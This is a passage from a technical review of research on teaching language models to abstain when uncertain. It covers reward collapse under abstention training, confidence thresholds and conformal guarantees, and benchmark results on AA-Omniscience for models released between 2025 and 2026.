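*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the pressure on a model to change how often it answers is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability that it answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers often add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. The paper proves that this pull contains the same factor, so it also fades as the model stops answering, which is when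 it is needed to restore answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress on a training graph.

Their proof applies only if answering every question would lose points on average, which happens when the model's overall accuracy is below the threshold. The puzzle experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues roughly fit this. Without a penalty, their model solved about 84% of puzzles. A penalty of 20, with a threshold of 95%, made it abstain on everything. A penalty of 10, with a threshold of 91%, raised abstention on easy puzzles to 97% after 80 training steps, but it fell back to 10% by step 300, so collapse is not always permanent when accuracy is below the threshold.

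The proof also covers a simplified model and doesn't strictly apply to an ordinary transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. In experiments, though, a real model with 1.5 billion parameters took less than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped but eventually started answering again, in the one run Che and colleagues tried.

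GRPO causes a further problem when answers are rare. If a group has one answer and seven abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation gives the answer an advantage of +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the model learns to answer when its chance of being right is above 50% instead of 90%.

### Remedies

Che and colleagues recommend having the model answer every question and state its confidence during training, as RLCR does, and applying a confidence threshold only when people use it. Because the model never withholds an answer during training, training can always correct confidence that is too low. In their tests, this approach improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

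In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep abstention as a possible reply but change what training maximises. They give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a "fallback", which can be an abstention or any other safe way of giving up. They first trained a small network to navigate mazes in which the fallback was a safe square near the start. With ordinary algorithms, use of the safe square fell towards zero when the fallback reward was 0.1, and the network went there every time when the reward was 0.3 or more. Adding a bonus for varied behaviour did not help.

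Their solution is to maximise

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

The slope of log x is 1/x, so a small increase in the success rate counts for more when success is rare. This offsets the fading signal. The logarithm can't help when a group of attempts contains no successes, and the maze network did better when the researchers sampled more attempts per maze.

The logarithms also change which behaviour is best. Suppose a model would be right half the time on some question and c is 0.8. Under the ordinary average score, the model should always abstain, because answering earns 0.5 on average and abstaining earns 0.8. The new formula is highest when the model answers 40% of the time. This keeps the model from giving up on hard questions, but it also means the model will sometimes guess.

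Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics. The prompt described in words which of five levels of caution to use. On problems from AIME, an American competition, the larger model got 79.1% wrong when told to be optimistic and always attempt an answer. When told to be careful and avoid guessing, it got 8.9% wrong, and the share it got right fell by only 3.1 percentage points. One model can evidently learn several levels of caution. But even at the most careful level, at most two-thirds of the answers the larger model gave were right, although c = 0.8 makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

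This model also gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than an RLCR model that abstained below a confidence threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues likewise found that reinforced hesitation beat an RLCR-style model on MATH whenever errors carried a penalty. Training directly on abstention seems able to work better in mathematics when it doesn't collapse, but in both cases the team that proposed the better-performing method ran the comparison.

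### Better abstention or better answers

A lower error rate after such training doesn't prove that the model has become better at choosing when to abstain, because it may just know more of the answers.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects by comparing TruthRL with the original model plus a filter that withheld its least certain answers. The filter was set so that both systems answered the same share of questions. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model had got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% of those withheld by the best filter, which used semantic entropy. The two systems were about equally good at choosing what to withhold, and TruthRL was ahead only because training had improved its answers.

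The researchers then trained models with a plain right-or-wrong reward and added a small classifier that used the model's internal activity to decide which answers to show. The share of shown answers that were wrong was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and the new system did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The lead is narrow, but it means a developer can train for accuracy alone and get similar results, provided something else decides when to abstain. Similarly, Terven and colleagues found no consistent gain over three repetitions from their three changes to reinforcement learning, but they did find one from a separately trained marker.

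Zhang and colleagues also report that TruthRL's coverage barely changed when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. In the TruthRL paper's experiments on CRAG, however, the same kind of change raised the abstention rate from 15% to 34%. How much developers can control abstention through the reward apparently depends on the model and the questions.

### New subjects, long answers and larger models

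Some of what these models learn carries over to new subjects. Arora and colleagues tested their mathematics model on AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable and poorly specified questions from subjects such as history and medicine. At its most cautious setting, the model scored 0.68 on a measure that penalizes both answering questions it should decline and declining questions it should answer, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary Qwen3-4B chat model.

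The level of confidence carries over less well than the ability to rank answers. On SimpleQA's short factual questions, Wu and colleagues' mathematics model had an AUROC of 0.70, up from 0.56 before training. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can learn calibration independently of facts. But their model got only 6% of the questions right, so an error of 0.46 suggests that its average stated confidence was still about 50%.

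TruthRL shows a similar limit in the other direction, when a model trained on factual questions is tested on school mathematics. The model's error rate fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, but it abstained on only 2.7% of the problems. Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on trivia. When tested on real Google queries, all of these models scored below a system that never answers.

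The loss of accuracy depends on whether the model abstains during training or afterwards. Training with RLCR or Wu's version reduces accuracy very little, because the model still answers every question. Correct answers are lost later, when someone applies a confidence threshold and withholds the answers that fall below it. One RLCR model, which was first trained on 500 written analyses of uncertainty, was an exception. Its accuracy outside mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on a right-or-wrong reward.

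There is little evidence on long answers, because most of these studies mark a single short answer. Wu and colleagues had their model give a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, although the training data marked only the final answer. Multiplying these confidences gives one figure to score, but it hides overconfidence in individual steps, since ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to find the weakest step. With that method, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79, with GPT-5 judging which steps were correct. A biography has no final answer to mark, so this training would not work for biographies without a way to check separate facts.

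A fallback reward may work better on long tasks. Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play Minesweeper, in which one wrong move ends the game. A reward of 0.5 for stopping safely raised its win rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and lowered the share of games it lost to mines from 17.0% to 6.0%. The researchers suspect that learning to play safe kept the model in winnable positions.

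The models in these experiments mostly had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are likely to have. Larger models might do better because they tend to have better information about their own reliability, but size might make little difference to collapse, which comes from the mathematics of the reward. Wu and colleagues found that stated confidence rose with accuracy for GPT-5 and o4-mini on BeyondAIME, but hardly at all for the other leading models they tested. OpenAI may have trained its models with rewards like these, but testing the finished models can't confirm it.

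## Confidence thresholds added after training

A system can abstain even if nobody has trained its model to. The model answers every question, a separate step gives each answer a confidence score, and the system replaces answers that score below a threshold with "I don't know". The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues added to GPT-5 and three other models was a simple version with only two possible scores. If the score has more possible values, the operator can make the system more or less cautious at any time by moving the threshold.

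### The risk-coverage curve

Moving the threshold changes both coverage and risk, which is the share of the answers given that are wrong. (The error rate is a share of all questions.)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 75 right, and ranks its answers by confidence. The table shows invented results for five thresholds.

| Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Coverage | Risk | Right answers withheld |
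|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 55 |
| 40 | 1 | 40% | 2.5% | 36 |
| 60 | 3 | 60% | 5% | 18 |
| 80 | 10 | 80% | 12.5% | 5 |
| 100 | 25 | 100% | 25% | 0 |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. At 60% coverage, the system avoids 22 of the 25 errors but also withholds 18 of the 75 right answers. If the scores were random, the risk would stay near 25% at every threshold. If they ranked the answers perfectly, the risk would be zero up to 75% coverage.

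Comparing the accuracy of systems with different coverage (the share of questions they answer) can mislead. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention*, which compares TruthRL with a filter, Zhang and colleagues imagine one system that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so the paper compares systems at the same coverage.

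Real curves differ greatly between models. According to *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of questions at full coverage and on 98.7% of its most confident 30%. Keeping only that 30% removes nearly all the errors, but also about two-thirds of the right answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed flat as coverage fell. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% at full coverage to 55.1% at 30%, so a confidence filter would have made the answers shown less reliable.

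The choice of score also matters. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares a score based on average token probabilities with one obtained by asking the model to check its own answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer 0.9% of questions at a risk of 10% using token probabilities, and 46.3% using self-checking. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, self-checking helped much less and did worse than another simple probability score.

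### Recalibration

A threshold stated as a percentage works as intended only if the scores are calibrated. Developers can calibrate them with held-out data, which are graded answers to questions they have not used for anything else.

The simplest correction is temperature scaling. It converts each confidence p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by a temperature T, and converts the result back. Suppose answers with 95% confidence are right 75% of the time. The log-odds are 2.94 for 95% and 1.10 for 75%, so the T that corrects this is 2.94/1.10, or about 2.7. In practice, a program picks the T that best fits all the held-out answers.

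Terven and colleagues corrected Qwen3-14B's P(True) using a version with an added constant, fitted on 500 TriviaQA questions. On new questions, the Brier score improved from 0.314 to 0.189, but the AUROC stayed at 0.779. Since this correction doesn't reorder the answers, it doesn't change the risk-coverage curve, only where a given threshold falls on it. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, coverage dropped from 71% to 20% and risk from 36% to 23%.

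### What conformal abstention guarantees

A developer can also choose the threshold from a target risk. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses the loosest threshold that keeps the observed risk on held-out answers within the target. But a threshold can meet the target on a few hundred answers by luck. Conformal methods add a margin to account for this and have a proven statistical guarantee.

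Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied the idea to Google's Gemini Pro. The model gave one main answer and ten more with some randomness, then estimated how many of the ten agreed with the main one. That number was the score. They ran the model on a calibration set of n questions with known answers and chose the lowest threshold at which

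(wrong answers shown + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 99 calibration questions and α = 10%, the threshold may let through nine wrong answers. The added 1 treats the next user's question as though the system will get it wrong. With α = 5% and fewer than 19 calibration questions, no threshold satisfies the rule, and the system abstains on everything.

The proof assumes that the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Random draws from one source satisfy this. Under this assumption, the system gives a wrong answer to a new question with probability at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets. This bound holds for any model and any score, even a useless one.

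However, α limits the error rate, not the risk. The table gives results on TriviaQA with 800 calibration questions. The risks can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Target α | Error rate | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20% |

Both error rates were within their targets, but meeting the stricter target meant withholding far more answers, and the remaining answers were slightly less reliable than before. A simple score based on the answer's probability did better at α = 10%, with a risk of about 14%, and left 54% of questions unanswered. On a test with longer answers, the agreement score was much better than the probability score.

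The guarantee also holds only on average, so a particular calibration set can give a threshold that is too loose. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) split one set of questions into calibration and test sets in 5,000 different ways, and wrong answers exceeded both of the paper's targets in 37% of the splits.

Some methods give a stronger guarantee. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), the risk among the answers shown stays below α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. The basic version adds a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) to the observed risk, where m is the number of calibration answers above the threshold. For δ = 5% and m = 500, the margin is 6.1 percentage points, so certifying a risk of 10% requires an observed risk of at most 3.9%. With fewer than 185 answers, the margin alone exceeds 10 points. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration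 for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes a newer method, LEC, that controls this risk less conservatively.

### When users ask different questions

None of these guarantees holds if a developer calibrates a threshold on trivia and then uses it for medical questions. The model may be wrong far more often on the medical questions at the same confidence score, and the developer couldn't tell from the calibration data.

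Terven and colleagues found that a confidence threshold can transfer badly between datasets. They fitted their recalibration on TriviaQA. The method offers no formal guarantee, but with a threshold of 65%, no more than about 35% of the answers shown should be wrong. The error rate among those answers was 23% on TriviaQA and 63% on NQ-Open, which uses real Google queries.

In principle, a developer can correct for a change in the mix of questions by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that must keep risk below a limit while answering a minimum share of questions. Its method either certifies a threshold or refuses to certify one.

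They tested it in 1,024 simulated settings. When the method was given the exact change in the mix, it certified a threshold in 583 settings and never violated its guarantee. When it had to estimate the change, as a real developer would, it certified a threshold in only 8. A simpler method that did not allow for errors in its estimates violated the guarantee in 662. In a real test, with calibration on SQuAD and new questions from the news-based NewsQA, the method that allowed for these errors did not certify a threshold. This is safer than a false guarantee, but the developer then needs marked answers to the new kind of question.

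### Combining checks and stopping early

The signals behind a filter can also come from outside the model. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain when evidence is lacking with a gate that used three measurements, each between 0 and 1: agreement among three answers (A), stability when the question is rephrased (P), and the share of the answer's words found in the supplied text (C). The gate blocks an answer if

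1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55.

The main test had only 50 questions, ten of each of five kinds, and used the older models GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Without either safeguard, the models answered wrongly, or answered when they should have abstained, on 30% to 50% of the questions. The gate alone cut this to between 18% and 24%, and both safeguards together cut it to between 0% and 4%.

The gate failed mainly when two supplied sources disagreed. The two GPT-4o models picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, so seven out of ten such answers passed. The instruction prevented all such answers, but made these models abstain on one of the ten answerable questions. Combining the two did no better than the instruction alone for either GPT-4o model, and helped GPT-3.5-turbo by one question in 50. The gate was more useful in a second test with no supplied text, where GPT-3.5-turbo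 abstained as instructed on only 62 of 100 questions and the gate blocked every answer. But that test had no answerable questions, so it could not detect unnecessary abstention. The full system needs about 22 model calls per question.

Another approach reduces computation by stopping early when the model is unlikely to be right. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small probe to estimate, after every token of a model's reasoning, the probability that the final answer will be right. The system stops and abstains as soon as the estimate falls below a threshold. They tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition problems (OlympiadBench). The accuracy figures below count only the questions the system answered.

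| Model and test | Accuracy, no abstention | Accuracy, 90% abstention | Best rival, 90% abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, OlympiadBench | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 43% | 91% | 75% |

At this setting, Qwen's errors fell from 57% of all problems to about 1%, but its right answers also fell, from 43% to 9%. On GSM8K, abstaining on 10% of the problems raised accuracy from about 88% to 92%. The system usually stopped in the first half of the solution, so it also avoided much of the computation needed to write out wrong ones. A probe trained on either set of problems worked well on the other, but both sets are mathematics problems. The competing methods decided whether to abstain before the reasoning began or at one fixed point in it, so the experiment doesn't show whether stopping early identifies errors as well as checking a finished solution does.

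### Filters compared with abstention training

Zhang and colleagues compared filters with three abstention training methods: R-Tuning, TruthRL, and UCPO, a more recent reinforcement learning method. For each method, they set the filters to match the trained model's coverage. The table averages the results over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

| Trained method | Its coverage | Its risk | Original model, semantic entropy filter | Accuracy-trained model, probe filter |
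|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

A filter on the original model beat two of the three trained methods. To explain why it lost to TruthRL, Zhang and colleagues split the risk at coverage c into parts:

risk = r₀/c − g − ((1 − c)/c) × d

Here r₀ is the original model's risk at full coverage, g is the improvement from better answers, and d is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. In the example with 100 ranked answers, c is 0.6, r₀ is 0.25, d is 22/40 and g is zero, which gives 0.417 − 0.367 = 0.05, or 5%. TruthRL's advantage over the semantic entropy filter came from g, which was about 5 percentage points. A filter can't improve g because it never changes an answer.

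Ordinary accuracy training sometimes made the models' own confidence signals worse, but a probe refitted after training worked about as well as before. A probe adds almost no computation per question, although someone has to mark answers to train it. Semantic entropy needs no marked answers, but the model has to generate several answers to each question.

Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. For the first, they used reinforcement learning (RL) to train four versions of the model to answer or abstain, training each version three times. The versions differed in how many replies the training compared at once, whether it paired each question with one confidence threshold or three, and whether the penalty varied with the threshold. For the second, they left the model unchanged and filtered its answers by P(True) or by the estimate of a separately trained marker.

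The next table shows points per 100 questions, averaged over confidence thresholds (t) of 65% and 85%. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and an abstention scores 0.

| System | Coverage, TriviaQA | Risk, TriviaQA | Points, TriviaQA | Coverage, NQ-Open | Risk, NQ-Open | Points, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.86 |
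| RL, groups of four, one threshold | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.94 | 12.8% | 55.6% | −3.81 |
| RL, groups of eight, one threshold | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.12 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −3.56 |
| RL, groups of eight, three thresholds | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |
| Same, with a fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −2.67 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −7.69 |
| P(True) filter | 71.0% | 35.7% | −7.52 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −22.94 |
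| P(True) filter, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
| Trained marker, recalibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the original model answered 45% of the questions correctly and 34% incorrectly. The recalibrated filter removed most of the wrong answers but also nearly two-thirds of the right ones, while the trained marker lost only about two-fifths of the right ones.

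The 8,000 marked answers alone do not explain the marker's lead, because refitting the original P(True) score on the same answers gave no improvement. The marker had learned to use something in the questions and answers that P(True) did not capture. Which of the RL versions did better varied from one repetition to the next.

The comparison between filtering and training is uneven. The marker also needed training, on 2,000 questions compared with 504 for each RL run, though its runs took about 40 minutes each compared with two hours for RL. It also adds a scoring step to every answer, which the RL models don't need. Automatic grading was another weakness, since a partial review found 40 correct answers graded as wrong. Correcting them hardly changed the marker's lead on TriviaQA.

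A developer can use a confidence threshold to remove most errors without changing the model that answers. The main drawback is losing correct answers, and a better confidence score reduces that loss more than a stricter threshold does. On NQ-Open, however, no system scored better than one that always abstains.

### Confident errors

Errors that a model repeats are the hardest for a filter to catch. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common these errors are and how well several methods detect them. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in its main response and in all 15 further samples.

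In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If that continues, filters based on agreement will catch a shrinking share of errors.

In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, it scored only 0.36 to 0.54, near or below chance. It can fall below chance because a model's right answers sometimes vary while these errors never do. A probe trained on the model's activations scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, so the activations contain some information about them even when the answers all agree.

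A second model can make self-consistent errors easier to detect. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues had another model read each answer and trained a second probe on that model's activations. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.93. This helps most with errors peculiar to one model. If both models have learned the same falsehood from their training text, the second is unlikely to help, and catching the error requires a source outside both.

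## Tests of released models

Most of the training experiments used small open models. Outsiders can't rerun the training of the leading commercial models, but they can test the released versions. If training could not reduce guessing, or always removed too many right answers as well, the best chatbots should all still invent facts at about the same rate.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience in November 2025 to measure what models know and how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Since then, models with similar knowledge have differed several-fold in how often they give wrong answers.

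### The questions

The original 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One asks which county contained a 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case, and another asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. The team also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard.

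Models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt tells them to make it clear if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the question about coke, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

### The index and the hallucination rate

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Artificial Analysis reports the share of correct answers and two other measures:

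index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The index is the average score per 100 questions when an error loses one point (L = 1). It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers scores 0. A score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the paper.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, so it is not the chance that an answer is wrong. Suppose a model gets 61.6% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 49.8%. It gives a wrong answer to 49.8% of the other 38.4%, which is 19.1% of all the questions. Its index is 61.6 − 19.1 = 42.5.

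Two models from the first results show how misleading the rate can be on its own. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26%, and GPT-5 had 81%. Haiku got 16% of the questions right and was wrong on 26% of the other 84%, or 22% of all questions. GPT-5 got 39% right and 49% wrong. Haiku abstained far more often, but its answers were no more reliable. Leaving out partly correct answers, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's.

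The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 40 has a rate of 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on, its rate rises to 10/20, or 50%, although it makes the same errors as before.

### From November 2025 to September 2026

The table tracks the leading models' results on version 1 of the benchmark. Wrong answers are shown as a share of all questions and can be calculated from the other columns. An asterisk marks any other figure calculated this way.

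| Model | Results from | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 53% | 88% | 40% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 46%* | 36% | 20% | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apr 2026 | 55%* | 50% | 22% | 33 |
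| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 65% | 64% | 22% | 43* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 62%* | 51% | 19% | 43 |

(The row for GPT-6 Astra is approximate, since it combines the hallucination rate at the model's maximum reasoning effort with the index at the next setting down.)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released soon afterwards, took the lead because it answered more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* notes that the model had the same 88% hallucination rate as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

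GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page lists it with the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but an index of only 20, which implies that 37% of its answers were wrong. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives its hallucination rate as 86% and warns that this does not mean most of its answers are false.

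Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got about as many questions right as Gemini 3 Pro, roughly 55%, but the share it got wrong fell from about 40% to 22%. It probably abstained mainly on questions that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong. If Google had simply made the model more reluctant to answer, it should have got fewer questions right as well, unless new knowledge happened to make up for the loss.

OpenAI made a similar change later in the year. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Given the approximate accuracy figures in the table, this means wrong answers fell from about 38% to 19% of all questions.

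According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 answered more often when it was uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, and its hallucination rate was 14 percentage points higher, at 50%.

There was a smaller rise between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) gives more precise figures. Fable 5 answered 65.4% of the questions correctly and had a rate of 63.6%, so it answered 22.0% of all questions wrongly. Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% correctly and had a rate of 72.6%, so it answered 23.8% wrongly. The shares of right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so the index did not change. But a user who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one should prefer the older model.

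Some of these results also combine answers from more than one model. When a safety filter flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that this happened on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions.

### Gemini 4 and version 1.1

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than on version 1, and results from the two versions are not comparable. (Fable 5.1 was an exception, with an index of 46 instead of 43.)

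Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Together, these figures mean that it got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong, and gave partial answers or none to the rest. Fable 5.1 got more right, 68%, but it also got about 22% wrong. The table shows how each would score per 100 questions with different penalties for an error.

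| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 is ahead only if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point. With a penalty of nine points, it scores far below zero, which is what a model that never answers would score, while Carbon still scores above zero. In the SimpleQA experiment of February 2026, by contrast, all four leading models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 unless a consistency check filtered their answers. The questions are different, and those models had been told the exact penalty, but the gap is large enough to suggest progress.

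Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier model in the same family, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of the questions. Its index was not among the top three, so it probably had less knowledge than Carbon or abstained more readily. With an index of 46 or less and a hallucination rate of 4%, it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) confuses these measures when it calls Carbon, rather than Argon, the model least likely to hallucinate. The article also treats Carbon's score of 54 out of 100 as evidence that even the best models are far from consistently reliable, although Carbon lost most of the other 46 points on questions where it gave no full answer. Its errors account for only about nine of those points, counting both the missed point and the one-point penalty for each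 error.

For short factual questions, these results are strong evidence against the view that a knowledgeable model must hallucinate often. They do not show how many right answers Carbon withheld. Measuring that would take a second run in which the model must guess, like the one Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

A model can also easily achieve a low rate without knowing much. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for version 1. Such a small model can't know many of the answers, so it presumably declined to answer almost every question.

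### A leaderboard that penalises guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued that models guess partly because popular leaderboards reward it. Artificial Analysis now penalizes hallucination in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, which currently combines nine benchmarks. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10 percentage points based on accuracy and 5 on one minus the hallucination rate.

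Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 5 wrong, and abstains on 45. Its rate is 10%, so it earns 5 points for accuracy and 4.5 for its low rate, or 9.5 in total. If it guessed on the other 45 questions and got 9 of them right, it would earn 5.9 points for accuracy and nothing for its rate. Guessing would raise its accuracy from 50% to 59% but lower its total score under this formula by more than a third.

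Under this formula, a model that never answers earns 5 points, the same as a model that gets half the questions right and half wrong. The rate covers only questions the model fails to answer correctly, and abstaining on those earns full marks. The original index has a similar problem, since it gives both models 0. Jackson and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point, which would give the model that answers everything 25 and leave the one that never answers at 0.

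The timing offers only weak support for the idea that this scoring caused the fall in hallucination rates. AA-Omniscience was already part of the Intelligence Index in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came later, still had a rate of 92%. Anthropic's rates rose over the summer. Accuracy also has twice the weight in the current version, so a company can gain more by improving that. The record shows at most that Google and OpenAI found ways to cut guessing while a prominent ranking rewarded doing so.

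There is little sign that developers have improved their scores by training on the published questions. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets in version 1.1 differed by an average of 0.2 points. A developer could still train on similar questions, which would be harder to detect.

### What AA-Omniscience leaves out

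The prompt asks models to admit ignorance, but most chatbot users don't. A model that abstains well when asked to might guess more in an ordinary conversation, since small changes in instructions have changed the behaviour of GPT-5-mini and other models. The results therefore show what a model can do when the user asks it to be cautious.

The grading is also strict. One question was about which version of a software library introduced a feature, and the grader's instructions were to mark "1.5" wrong because the full answer was "1.5.0", though few people would call that a hallucination. All the questions are in English, and many draw on sources from English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues warn that the wording may favour models from the same family as GPT-5, which wrote the questions.

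A model's performance can also differ greatly between subjects, which a single overall rate does not show. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. Someone choosing a model for legal research would learn more from the results for law than from the overall ranking.

Every question on AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model that abstains there is admitting that it doesn't know it. Recognizing that a question has no answer, or lacks necessary information, is a different skill. AbstentionBench, the 2025 collection that Arora and colleagues used to test their mathematics model, covers such questions and showed that training models to reason had lowered their abstention. This fits the "hallucination tax" that Shi and colleagues measured. A leading model could therefore have a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience and still answer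 a question that can't be answered.

### Which part of training made the difference?

Model size does not explain the differences. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models answered more questions correctly but did not consistently guess less. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, scored better on the index than several models that beat it on most other tests, because its hallucination rate, 51%, was among the lower ones.

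More reasoning before each answer isn't an obvious explanation either. GPT-6 Astra had an index of 44 at its high reasoning setting and 43 at the next one up.

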